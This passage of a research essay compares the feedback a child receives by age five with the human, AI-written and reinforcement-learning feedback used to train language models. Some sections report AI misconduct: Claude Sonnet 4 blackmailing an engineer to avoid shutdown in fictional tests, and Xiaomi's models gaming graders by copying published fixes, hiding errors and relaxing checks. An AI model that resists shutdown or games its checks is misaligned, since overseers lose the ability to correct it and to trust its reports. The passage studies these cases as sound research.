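Liu and colleagues tested their reward models and other AI judges on several collections of labelled answers, including PPE and RMB. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes PPE as containing more than 16,000 real human preferences. These come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. RMB's labels came instead from GPT-4o, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026).

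| Judge | Score on human votes (PPE) | Score on GPT-4o's labels (RMB) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.3% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 73.8% |
| Skywork reward model, 26 million pairs | 77.3% | 86.4% |
| The same with reversed pairs added | 79.8% | 89.3% |

The general-purpose models agreed with human votes about two thirds of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best reward model reached almost 80%. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time when they compared summaries, so these AI judges agreed with human voters roughly as often as people can agree with each other, though the comparison is loose because the material was different. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and current models may well be better judges.

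All four models in the table scored higher on GPT-4o's labels than on human votes, as did nearly every other model with a score on both. This may be partly because users vote on matters of taste that no judge could predict, and the two tests also differ in their prompts and format. But the gap could also arise if AI judges make some of the same mistakes. GPT-4o scored 3.2 points higher than Claude on GPT-4o's labels, but only 0.4 points higher on human votes.

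If a model wrote the answers to a test, a reward model can score well by copying that model's mistakes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* lists AI judges among the sources of labels for RewardBench 2 as well, so the large gain from UltraFeedback may be slightly overstated. Human votes are also imperfect, and *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) treats them as a "noisy target" because they include the voters' biases.

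### Whether AI labels count as independent evidence

There is a good case for counting AI-written labels as feedback. They are cheap enough to cover far more situations than paid workers could, and the standard used to write them can be made public. They are also easy to renew, because an AI judge can label a new model version's answers as soon as the model produces them.

An AI judge can draw only on the principles it is given, its own training and the answers in front of it. If it misunderstands a principle, it will probably do so in thousands of comparisons, and the extra labels will only make the reward model more confident in the mistake.

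Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. If n judgments of the same pair are equally reliable, and the errors in any two of them have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent judgments:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*DIAL* (2026) gave 22 AI judges pairs of answers in both orders, because the order can affect the choice. It dropped one judge that declared too many ties, which left up to 42 AI judgments and at most one human label per pair. It collected 321,668 AI judgments on the largest of three datasets. At 42 per pair, that many judgments would require fewer than 8,000 pairs.

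*DIAL* allows for dependence between judgments of the same pair. If the correlation were 0.5, the 42 judgments would provide about as much information as two independent ones, and adding more judges could not raise that figure above two. If the correlation were 0.2, they would be equivalent to between four and five. These correlations are hypothetical, but they show that we can learn little from the number of AI judgments unless we also know how similar their errors are.

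Judging more prompts does not correct mistakes that come from a general bias. Ai2 found that GPT judges tend to choose longer answers. Its pairs of answers from a large and a small model also favour length, because larger models write longer answers. Mixing the two kinds of label therefore does not cancel the bias.

Judging models also tend to favour answers from their own model family. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) notes that this bias can be measured only when exactly one of the two answers comes from the judge's family. In *Constitutional AI*, the same model wrote both answers, so family bias could not have decided the comparisons. The risk is greater when the answers come from different models, as in UltraFeedback. Researchers can reduce some biases once they know about them. *Opening LLM Judges* found patterns inside the judging models that correspond to position and length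 bias, and used them to switch these biases off.

Shared errors can also affect how a model behaves. When Anthropic trained its 2022 models too long on the reward model's scores, the models began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. One such reassurance might be harmless, but the reward model kept rewarding them.

Kutasov and colleagues encountered a more serious case when they tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional tests, where it sometimes, for example, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained it on about 10,000 transcripts that an AI judge had checked for good behaviour, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the reward model was even less effective. The researchers believe that the reward model, like Claude, was poor at judging how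 to behave in such situations.

The same work also contains the best evidence that AI-written feedback can teach a model more than its existing habits. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write advice for users facing ethical dilemmas, then reread each answer beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it. Training on the final answers reduced misconduct to about 1%. Without the last rewrite, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The answers were demonstrations rather than comparisons, but they were written by the same model that had misbehaved. When it could consult the constitution and revise, it produced better conduct than it showed by default, and training made that conduct more common.

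AI-written feedback is therefore a little like corrections from a babysitter whose employers, the child's parents, have left a page of house rules. The sitter may correct the child a hundred times in an evening, and the child can learn from every correction. But the parents made their judgments once, when they wrote the page, and the sitter's own upbringing settles whatever it leaves out. The parents can't find out whether the sitter has misunderstood a rule by collecting more of the same sitter's corrections. They have to watch for a while themselves, much as Liu and colleagues used a small set of human labels to find where their reward model went wrong.

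## Records of large reinforcement-learning runs

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, received about 5.3 million rewards in reinforcement learning. That is nearly four times the number of human comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2. A program produced the rewards by checking whether each answer was correct and properly formatted. Most rewards in runs like this are for mathematics, code and similar tasks, and very few are for conduct.

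### From tasks to rewards

To set up a run with checkable rewards, developers collect tasks and a means of checking each one, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a piece of code. At each step of training, the model makes several attempts at every task in a batch. The checker scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. The number of rewards is

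scored rollouts = steps × tasks per step × rollouts per task

A small run in *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) had 90 steps, each with 4 prompts and 64 attempts per prompt, for a total of 23,040 attempts. The run took four hours on 12 graphics processors.

The model attempts each task several times because the usual algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each attempt with the others on the same task. In DeepSeek's version, each attempt gets an "advantage":

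advantage = (reward − average reward for the task) / standard deviation of those rewards

A positive advantage makes the tokens in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and gets four right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success changes the model more than a routine one. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, no attempt is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the group.

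The formula can therefore overstate how many rewards the model learned from. It can also understate how many rollouts the checker scored, because some developers discard groups in which every rollout got the same result and replace them with new ones until the batch is full.

Estimates of the number of attempts also depend on what a developer calls a step. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), which trained a model to plan a robot's actions, collected six rounds of 64 groups with six attempts each, or 2,304 attempts in total. The model was updated 206 times during those rounds. Someone who mistook each update for a new round would calculate about 79,000 attempts, roughly 34 times the actual number.

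### Five million answers

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give the settings for R1-Zero and for R1, a more polished model that followed it. The R1 recipe has become the standard reference for training models to reason, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). In R1-Zero's training, each step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, and there were 10,400 steps:

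10,400 × 32 × 16 = 5,324,800 scored rollouts

This is about 21 times the number of rollouts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues had the model write 8,192 answers at a time, split each set into 16 batches of 512, and used one batch per step, so the model wrote a new set only 650 times. Multiplying 8,192 by the number of steps gives 85 million, but this counts each answer 16 times.

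R1-Zero's training run went through its questions 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 different questions with an average of 26 attempts at each. By the counting rules used earlier for the invented training run, R1-Zero received 5.3 million delivered signals covering at most 208,000 situations, and no human judged its answers. Its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run.

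People still contributed to the rewards, because a checker needs a correct answer or a reliable test. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the same paper, describes how DeepSeek prepared 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites. The websites keep their tests private, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate new ones. The researchers then ran correct submissions to find faulty tests, and incorrect ones to find tests that could catch mistakes. The people who wrote those submissions never saw the model's answers, but their work helped determine which answers earned a reward.

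### Fewer than 4,000 tasks

A run can deliver many rewards without covering many situations. For the reasoning stage of its Qwen3 model, Alibaba used only 3,995 tasks, about one fiftieth of R1-Zero's implied total. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the largest model's AIME score rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 training steps.

The number of rewards depends on the batch size. With R1-Zero's 512 rollouts per step, 170 steps would give about 87,000 rewards, or 22 per task. With 25,088 rollouts per step, the size of a large batch in 2026, the same 170 steps would give 4.3 million, or more than 1,000 per task. Qwen's developers found that large batches and many rollouts per task helped, so 87,000 is probably too low.

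The Qwen3 team also chose tasks that were as hard as possible but still within the model's reach. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a task it always solves or always fails, so 4,000 well-chosen tasks may be more useful than a much larger number of easy ones. But R1-Zero and Qwen3 started from different models, so their scores do not show which set of tasks was more effective.

### Run sizes in 2026

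Two open reports from October 2026 give enough detail to estimate the size of newer runs. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes Nvidia's models, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes Pro and Flash, two models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi.

| Run | Steps | Tasks × rollouts per step | Scored rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10,400 | 32 × 16 | 5,324,800 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, main stage | 120 | 512 × 16 | 983,040 |
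| MiMo-V2.6, each model | 30 | 1,568 × 16 | 752,640 |
| Nemotron vision-reasoning teacher | 134 | 256 × 16 | 548,864 |
| Nemotron reasoning teacher | 80 | 256 × 16 | 327,680 |
| Nemotron video teacher | 60 | 128 × 16 | 122,880 |

Two of these rows are less certain than the others. Xiaomi's 30 steps come from a timeline of the training runs, which may not show every step. Nvidia gives a "global batch size of 8,192, with 16 rollouts generated per sample" for its main stage. If the 8,192 are rollouts, the total is just under a million rollouts, but if they are prompts, it is 15.7 million. The smaller figure is more likely, because Nvidia gives batch sizes for the later stages in rollouts.

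The newer runs have fewer rollouts, but each is much longer, so the lower count does not show that developers now use less reinforcement learning than in 2025. During a rollout, the model may edit files, run programs and search for information before it finishes. An average MiMo rollout contained 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, while R1-Zero could write at most 32,768 tokens per answer for most of its training. Each rollout still usually ends in a single main reward, so each reward now covers much more behaviour.

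The "teachers" in the table are specialist models that Nvidia trained separately, then used to train the final model through distillation. The four Nemotron rows add up to about two million rewards, excluding rewards for the teachers for agent tasks (such as software engineering and search), image tools and conversation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar design with more than ten teachers.

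In distillation, the final model (the student) writes an answer, and a teacher gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. For Nemotron, the signal at each token is

signal = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 50% and the student gives it 25%, the signal is 0.69 and training makes the token more likely. Where they agree, the signal is zero. Nemotron's student generated about 56,000 answers at this stage. If they averaged 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, the student received about 280 million token-level signals. Either 56,000 or 280 million would therefore be a defensible count for this stage. The student receives the teachers' millions of rewards only indirectly, much as a child benefits from a parent's schooling.

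### What a rollout costs

Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. If the runs lasted 30 steps, each rollout cost about $3.45 for Pro and $1.20 for Flash. For Pro, generating the rollouts used 43.8% of the computation, training on them used 43.5%, and grading used 12.7%.

Automatic feedback is not especially cheap. Grading alone cost about 44 cents per Pro rollout, roughly 60 times what Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 for a human comparison. However, their workers compared clips lasting a second or two, whereas a person would need hours to read a rollout the length of a novel.

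Over the run, scores on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 for Pro and from 48.7 to 65.7 for Flash.

Reinforcement learning still used far fewer tokens than pre-training. Thirty steps of *MiMo-V2.6* come to about 100 billion tokens, while Pro's pre-training used 30 trillion, or 300 times as many. The difference in cost was probably much smaller, because in reinforcement learning the model has to write the text before it can train on it, and long rollouts are expensive to process. Agent tasks also need sandboxes, which are isolated environments where a model can use software. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a cluster that can manage hundreds of thousands of them at once. Companies other than these two may spend very different amounts.

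### What the rewards grade

R1-Zero's training rewarded only correct answers and formatting that put the reasoning and the final answer in separate, labelled parts. A model could earn all of these rewards without learning anything about honesty or kindness.

For R1, DeepSeek added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage of reinforcement learning. If the batch size stayed at 512, those 400 steps contained about 205,000 of the stage's 870,000 rollouts. Some of these were still on mathematics and code. The general questions included 66,000 about helpfulness and 12,000 about harmlessness. Even if every rollout in the last 400 steps had been on one of these two kinds of question, in the same proportions, only about 32,000 would have been about harmlessness, which is less than 4% of the stage's rollouts.

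Two reward models supplied the scores, one for helpfulness and one for safety. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 comparisons labelled by its own DeepSeek-V3 model, which judged each pair four times. DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 responses marked safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. The safety model scored R1's reasoning as well as its final answer, so R1 could lose reward for harmful content that appeared only in its reasoning.

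These few steps seem to have had a large effect. During the second stage, R1's score rose from 62% to 88% on AlpacaEval and from 76% to 92% on Arena-Hard, two tests that estimate how much people would like a model's answers. Its AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. Guo and colleagues kept this part short because longer training against reward models could lead R1 to exploit the reward models' weaknesses. Developers may therefore give far fewer rewards for conduct than for mathematics partly because they have no way to check conduct that is reliable enough for a long run.

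Newer reports give the share of each type of task. In *MiMo-V2.6*, coding made up 68% of the training tasks, visual design 13%, general tool use 12%, cybersecurity 4% and following long contexts 3%. Conduct had no category of its own. In the cybersecurity tasks, the model earned a reward for making a program crash at a known flaw. This is a normal part of security research, but it has no obvious counterpart in a child's upbringing. Nvidia trained its reasoning teacher on 90% science, 5% mathematics and 5% competitive programming.

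Other Nvidia runs do include judgments of how a model treats its users. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) calls its stage of checkable rewards the "primary training stage" and leaves reinforcement learning from human feedback until last. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) puts safety and conversation in the same stage as mathematics, code, office work and many other tasks. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, a teacher model trained mainly on human preferences guided about 27% of the answers in the distillation stage, a much larger share than R1's. But that teacher was mainly meant to improve conversation, so most of its guidance probably had little to do with right and wrong.

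Training on tasks without a definite answer also takes fewer people than it used to. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4 both to attempt such tasks and to score its own attempts using written rubrics. The company reports that this worked well with only a small set of human annotations.

### Where a test reaches conduct

The line between skill and conduct is less clear for agents, because an agent can complete a task and do damage along the way. For the tool-use tasks in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), the reward is normally the share of the required criteria that the model meets, minus a deduction for prohibited content. If the model makes a forbidden change or causes a side effect nobody asked for, the reward becomes

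reward = 0.25c − 0.25

where c appears to be the share of criteria met. A model that does everything it was asked but also deletes an unrelated file would get 0 instead of 1, which is no better than doing nothing. If it tries to break into the system behind the test environment, it gets −0.25 however much of the task it completed.

This is close to a parent's prohibition, and a program can apply it thousands of times. But its designers had to decide in advance what to forbid, so it misses anything they left out. A parent can object to something she never thought to mention, such as a child putting toast in the video player.

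Xiaomi used AI graders to look for problems that tests might miss. For some coding tasks, the grader scored both the finished code and the way the model had worked, including whether it gathered evidence and checked its changes. The reward was

reward = test result × solution score × behaviour score

with 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. If the code passes and the two scores are 0.9 and 0.5, the reward is 0.45. If it fails, the reward is 0 however careful the model was. Good working habits can therefore increase the reward for a success but never earn anything after a failure, while a parent can praise a child for owning up to a mistake or making an honest attempt.

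### Practice or upbringing

Guo and colleagues describe R1-Zero's training as trial and error. They gave the model incentives "rather than explicitly teaching the model how to solve a problem", and it began to write longer answers, check its own work and try other approaches. Its post-training included no demonstrations of these behaviors, though its pre-training text may well have contained similar reasoning.

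Reinforcement learning resembles the way children learn many skills. A toddler stacking blocks can see for herself whether the tower stands, and after enough attempts she gets better. Skills learned through practice can also transfer to new situations. Xiaomi trained a model with four versions of the software through which an agent acts, and tested it with three others. Its average score with the unfamiliar versions rose from about 50% to 66% during training.

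A toddler stacking blocks can use what she noticed in her first attempt during her second, but a model's 16 attempts at a task all start from the same point and can't draw on one another. She can also see which block slipped, while a model may get one number for a rollout of more than 100,000 tokens. Some developers add penalties for particular mistakes, such as a badly formed command.

A more serious objection is that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, made this argument at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported in "'Sock puppets'" (November 2026). If models are learning to game the grading, more rewards of this kind could make their behaviour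 worse.

Xiaomi's records contain clear examples of such gaming. In one task, the model had to fix a bug in pytest, a program for testing software. It installed a newer version of pytest and looked up the published fix. In other tasks, it downloaded the corrected file or read the discussion where developers had solved the problem. A checker that only runs tests gives full reward for a copied fix, so training makes copying more likely.

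The company removed leaked solutions, cut off network access and had another model search for remaining ways to cheat until that model could find none. In the final runs, auditors confirmed cheating in fewer than 2% of rollouts, and the grader set the reward to zero when it found cheating in the coding tasks it compared. Each step had 25,088 rollouts, so 2% would be about 500 cases per step, not counting any undetected cheating.

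Graders also affected less blatant behaviour. Without a grader, models under pressure to pass tests increasingly hid errors, relaxed checks and added code for cases that might never arise. Models trained with a grader tended to make smaller, more precise changes. This supports Christiano's concern about rewarding scores, but suggests that developers can reduce the problem by examining how a model got its result. But the grader is also a language model, and a model in training could learn to exploit its mistakes too.

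Children also game their instructions. A child told to tidy her room may push everything under the bed, and a parent who checks only the floor will praise her for it. That parent is running a test, while one who also looks under the bed is giving feedback on conduct. Most of the rewards in these runs come from tests, so R1-Zero's five million rewards are more like the feedback a child gets from her own attempts at building towers than like her parents' prohibitions and praise.

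## The totals placed on common scales

At the rate Dahl observed, a child would receive about 180,000 interventions between her first and fifth birthdays. InstructGPT's developers collected 33,207 rankings, and Llama 2's developers collected 1,418,091 comparisons. The child's total is therefore more than five times InstructGPT's and about an eighth of Llama 2's. Whether the child or the model receives more feedback depends on the training run and, for the smaller runs, also on how feedback is counted.

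### From an hourly rate to four years

A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has 4,380 waking hours a year, or 17,520 from age one to five. With Dahl's 10.3 interventions an hour, that gives

10.3 × 4,380 ≈ 45,000 in a year

10.3 × 17,520 ≈ 180,000 in four years

Interventions over harm to others come to about 2,900 a year and 12,000 in four years.

The table applies the same arithmetic to the other observed rates. The discipline row uses the figure of one encounter every six to nine minutes, usually credited to Hoffman. The rates for prohibitions and affirmatives come from Hart and Risley, and each range runs from the family group with the lowest rate to the one with the highest. The praise row combines the share of parents' talk that was praise in Gunderson and colleagues' study with the amount parents talked in Hart and Risley's.

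| What the child receives | Per hour | One year | Age one to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10.3 | 45,000 | 180,000 |
| Interventions over harm to others | 0.67 | 2,900 | 12,000 |
| Discipline encounters | 6.7 to 10 | 29,000 to 44,000 | 117,000 to 175,000 |
| Prohibitions | 5 to 11 | 22,000 to 48,000 | 88,000 to 193,000 |
| Affirmatives | 5 to 32 | 22,000 to 140,000 | 88,000 to 561,000 |
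| Praise | 5 to 15 | 22,000 to 66,000 | 88,000 to 263,000 |

Adding up the last column would count many events more than once, because interventions, encounters and prohibitions overlap, and most praise is presumably also counted as an affirmative. A fairer total takes one negative row and one positive row. Interventions plus praise come to between 268,000 and 443,000 over the four years.

Starting the count at age one avoids including prohibitions for newborns, but the estimate is less certain at older ages. Dahl's last visits were at 24 months, so most of the 180,000 is extrapolation. The figure for harm to others is probably too high, because Dahl cites research in which harmful behaviour increases in the first half of the second year and then declines over the following years. Interventions over mess and danger may decline more slowly, since a three-year-old can reach more things than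 a toddler can.

### A quarter of the observed rate

Observers probably saw busier hours than average, so a cautious estimate can use a quarter of each rate. Four years at a quarter of the rate give the same total as one year at the full rate, so the "one year" column above also shows the cautious totals for ages one to five.

This severe cut would be right if, for example, a mother were with her child for half the child's waking hours and intervened half as often as the mothers in Dahl's study, and nobody else ever intervened. An even harsher assumption is that interventions happen only during one stretch a day like Dahl's visits, two and a half hours with a meal and an older sibling. The child would then receive about 26 interventions a day, or 38,000 in four years.

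Extrapolations from home visits have been wrong by about this much before. Shanahan on Literacy's *Is There Really a 30 Million-Word Gap?* describes a 2017 study in which Gilkerson and colleagues collected 49,765 hours of recordings from 329 families. They found a gap of about 4 million words, over two years by the blog's account, between the children of highly educated parents and those of much less educated parents. Hart and Risley's hourly rates imply a gap four times as large, 16 million words in two years, between professional families and families on welfare. The feedback rates may be more reliable than the word gap was, because a difference between two groups is usually less stable than an average and the two studies divided families differently. Still, a fourfold error is plausible, so any conclusion about children and models should hold even with an error that large.

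### Children and training runs side by side

In the next table, each intervention counts as one human judgment, and each separate action by the mother counts as one delivered signal. The mother took at most about seven actions per situation on average. Likewise, each discipline encounter counts as one judgment, and the two or three attempts within it count as delivered signals. Hart and Risley counted what parents said, so their figures are also delivered signals, and the number of judgments behind them is unknown. A dash means that the total was not counted.

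| | Human judgments | AI-written labels | Delivered signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child, interventions | 180,000 | 0 | 180,000 to 1.2 million |
| Child, interventions at a quarter of the rate | 45,000 | 0 | 45,000 to 300,000 |
| Child, discipline encounters | 117,000 to 175,000 | 0 | 234,000 to 526,000 |
| Child, prohibitions and affirmatives | — | 0 | 280,000 to 648,000 |
| InstructGPT | 46,000 | 0 | 281,000 |
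| Anthropic's assistant of early 2022 | 162,000 | 0 | — |
| *Constitutional AI* | 135,000 | 183,000 | — |
| Llama 2 | 1.4 million | — | — |
| Llama 3 | 5 to 10 million | — | — |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0 | 0 | 5.3 million |
| MiMo-V2.6, each model | — | — | 753,000 |

InstructGPT used 46,000 human judgments, counting both rankings and demonstrations. A child who receives interventions at Dahl's full rate would reach that number in almost exactly a year. At the same rate, she would need 31 years to match the number of comparisons used for Llama 2 and 118 years to match the number of rewards used for R1-Zero.

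*Constitutional AI* used 135,000 comparisons made by people, fewer than the child's 180,000 interventions. Adding the AI judge's labels raises the total to 318,000, which is more than her interventions but within the range for interventions and praise together. Later collections are far larger than any parent could provide. To match the 26 million pairs that trained the Skywork reward model, a parent would have to judge the child every two and a half seconds of her waking life for four years.

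The same calculation gives a break-even rate for every run, which is the hourly rate at which a child would draw level by age five:

- InstructGPT's rankings: 1.9 an hour
- Anthropic's early comparisons: 9.2 an hour
- MiMo-V2.6's rewards: 43 an hour
- Llama 2's comparisons: 81 an hour
- R1-Zero's rewards: 304 an hour, or one every 12 seconds

The full rates for interventions, encounters and prohibitions are all well above 1.9 an hour, the rate at which the child would match InstructGPT's rankings. A quarter of Dahl's rate is 2.6, so the child still received a little more. But a quarter of the lowest rate is 1.7 for discipline encounters and 1.25 for prohibitions, so on those figures InstructGPT received more. The comparison with Anthropic's early assistant is too close to call at the full rate, but at a quarter of it the assistant clearly received more.

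Llama 2's lead over the child is much safer. The 30 commands an hour that Bailey observed, not all of them feedback, come to about 526,000 in four years. Adding the 32 affirmatives an hour in professional families, the highest rate of encouragement observed, brings the child to 62 pieces of feedback an hour, still short of the 81 needed to match Llama 2. Counting up to seven actions per intervention and adding the highest estimate of praise raises the child's total to nearly 1.5 million, more than Llama 2's, but this compares signals delivered to the child with human judgments collected for the model.

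### What could reverse the InstructGPT result

The length of the waking day matters little. Using Hart and Risley's 14 hours instead of 12 raises all the child's totals by 17%.

The way rankings are counted matters much more. If each of InstructGPT's rankings counts once, the child receives more than five times as much feedback as the model. Counting every pair within a ranking as a comparison raises the model's total to between 199,000 and 1.2 million and reverses the result, so that the model receives slightly more than the child at the low end of that range and nearly seven times as much at the high end. The case for counting each ranking once is strong, but no assumption about the child's day changes the ratio as much as this choice does.

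The child's lead could also disappear if repeated problems are counted only once. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening passage with another prompt, and limited each customer to 200. A toddler's experience isn't filtered this way, and she may climb onto the same sofa every day for a month. If her parents intervened over the same thing more than about five times on average, she would have met fewer distinct problems than InstructGPT had ranking prompts. Five times seems low for most household rules. The child probably receives more human judgments than InstructGPT did, but on a narrower range of problems.

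The comparison with R1-Zero depends most on whether the child's feedback is counted as situations in which her mother intervened or as individual actions her mother took. R1-Zero received about 30 rewards for every such situation in the child's four years, but only four or five for every action. The same choice determines whether MiMo-V2.6 received more feedback than the child, because its total of 753,000 is more than her 180,000 situations but less than the 1.2 million actions they may have contained.

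### Words heard and words read

Demonstrations are language as well as feedback, so they can be compared with the language a child hears. If the average demonstration is 300 tokens long and a token counts as a word, InstructGPT's 12,725 demonstrations contain 3.8 million words and Llama 2's 27,540 contain 8.3 million. By Frank's estimates, a child has heard between 6 million and 60 million words by age five. A child in a talkative home, at the upper end of that range, has heard about 16 times as many words as InstructGPT's demonstrations contain and seven times as many as Llama 2's. A child at the lower end has heard somewhat fewer words than Llama 2's demonstrations contain.

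The assumed average of 300 tokens per answer is probably too high, since many of the answers by InstructGPT's contractors were far shorter. At an average of 50 tokens, the whole set would have about 640,000 words, less than a month of speech in a talkative home. Using the lower average changes the ratio by a factor of six, while the difference between a quiet home and a talkative one changes it by a factor of ten.

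Newer runs can exceed the child's total. If a tenth of Llama 3's ten million human-annotated examples were demonstrations of 300 tokens each, they would contain 300 million tokens, at least five times the number of words any child in Frank's range has heard by age five.

Most of what a child hears, however, isn't meant to show her how to behave, so pre-training text is a closer match for it. GPT-3's 500 billion tokens are between 8,000 and 83,000 times a five-year-old's total. Frank also mentions a leaked figure of 3.6 trillion for another company's model, which would be 60,000 to 600,000 times. For Llama 3's 15 trillion, the ratio is between 250,000 and 2.5 million, and a child who heard a million words a month would need 1.25 million years to hear that many. The choice of model and the choice of home each change the ratio by a factor of ten or more, but it is at least 8,000 in all of these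 comparisons.

The two learners differ just as much in how much feedback accompanies the language. Hart and Risley counted both words and feedback in the same families, so one rate can be divided by the other. Children heard one encouragement or prohibition for every 58 words in professional families, every 66 in working-class families and every 39 in families on welfare. InstructGPT had one human ranking for about every 15 million tokens GPT-3 was trained on. Llama 3, which used far more human annotation, had one example for every 1.5 million tokens. Even if observers overstated the rate of feedback fourfold and got the number of words right, a child would hear one piece of feedback every few hundred words. Llama 2 received far more human judgments than a young child does, but a child's feedback comes throughout nearly everything she hears, while a model is typically trained on trillions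 of tokens before anyone judges its answers.

### Conduct alone

Much of the feedback in these totals has little to do with right and wrong. Of the 180,000 interventions the child receives, 12,000 are about harm to others, and the rest are about her own safety or behavior that was merely inconvenient. A comparable count for a model would leave out feedback on mathematics, code, style and ordinary helpfulness.

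InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to roughly 2,300 prompts with sensitive content, so the child receives about five times as many judgments of this kind. Even at a quarter of the rate, she would receive 2,900, which is still slightly more. The contractors were also supposed to put helpfulness first, so the number of rankings that taught the model to avoid harm was probably well below 2,300.

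Anthropic's early assistant had 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, nearly four times the child's 12,000. The AI judge in *Constitutional AI* made 183,000, about 15 times the child's total. Llama 2 may have had about 140,000 safety comparisons (a rough guess), or 12 times the child's total. If only the 18% in which the annotator chose a safe answer over an unsafe one count as lessons in conduct, the Llama 2 figure falls to about 25,000, roughly twice the child's total.

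Counting only feedback on conduct removes most of the large reinforcement-learning runs' numerical lead over the child. R1-Zero received 5.3 million rewards, 30 times the number of interventions the child received, but none concerned conduct. DeepSeek-R1 received at most about 32,000 rewards for answers to questions about harmlessness, less than three times the child's total, and these scores came from a reward model rather than human judges.

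The child's total of 12,000 also depends on what counts as conduct. Dahl's category covers only physical harm such as hitting, biting and kicking. Conflicts over property made up another 3% of all the situations his observers logged, and breaches of social convention made up 2%. Most parents would consider snatching a toy a matter of conduct. Including both categories raises the rate from 0.67 to about 1.2 an hour and the four-year total to 21,000. The larger total still leaves out almost everything parents teach about honesty, because children under two have hardly begun to lie.

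Praise could change the total more than any of these adjustments. Parents praise children for sharing or being gentle with the cat, but Gunderson and colleagues' overall rate does not separate this praise from the rest. If it made up one instance in ten, which is only a guess, the child would receive between 9,000 and 26,000 more judgments of her conduct by age five. The upper figure would triple her total to about 38,000, not far below the 44,000 harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic collected in 2022.

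## Theoretical arguments about how much each signal teaches

Some signals teach far more than others, but a count gives every ranking, reward and reprimand equal weight. Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers are enough to pick one possibility out of a million. Llama 2's 27,540 demonstrations probably contained more bits than its 1.4 million comparisons. How much a signal teaches also depends on what the learner already knows, which is much harder to compare between a child and a model.

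### What a noisy comparison is worth

A comparison carries at most one bit, and mistakes reduce that. When OpenAI's researchers compared summaries for Stiennon and colleagues' project, they agreed with each other 73% of the time. Suppose that one summary in each pair really is better, and that two raters make mistakes independently and equally often. If each is right with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

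p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

This gives p ≈ 0.84, so each rater is wrong about one time in six. If either summary is equally likely to be the better one, the information in a label is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≈ 0.36 bit

At that rate, Llama 2's comparisons contain about half a million bits. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time for Anthropic's early assistant, so the same method gives 0.20 bit per comparison, or roughly 32,000 bits across all 162,000 comparisons.

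These figures depend on the raters' mistakes being independent. If both raters are biased toward long summaries, they will agree more often without being right more often, and the formula will give too high a figure. On the other hand, some disagreements are differences of taste, and then each label accurately records what one person likes.

A parent's "no" can carry more than one bit because it is fairly rare. Suppose a mother objects to one in ten of the things her toddler does, and the toddler cannot yet predict which. Each "no" then carries log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and each act that passes without comment carries 0.15 bit. The average is 0.47 bit per act, but nine out of ten of these signals are silences, which observers do not log. A "no" that the child fully expects carries almost no information. By the thirtieth time she climbs the same sofa, she probably knows the rule, so her mother's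 "no" mostly serves to enforce it.

### One bit per rollout

Rewards in reinforcement learning carry about as little information as comparisons. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that a rollout with a single final reward provides roughly one bit.

The argument follows from how the usual algorithms change the model, which is by multiplying two quantities. One is the direction of change that would make the rollout more likely, which depends only on the model and the text it wrote. The other is the advantage, a number that sets the size of the change and whether it makes the rollout more or less likely. Only the advantage depends on what the developers are rewarding, so the change cannot contain more information about what they reward than the advantage does. If the advantage can take B distinguishable values,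 that is at most log₂ B bits, or one bit for two values and four bits for sixteen, however long the rollout is.

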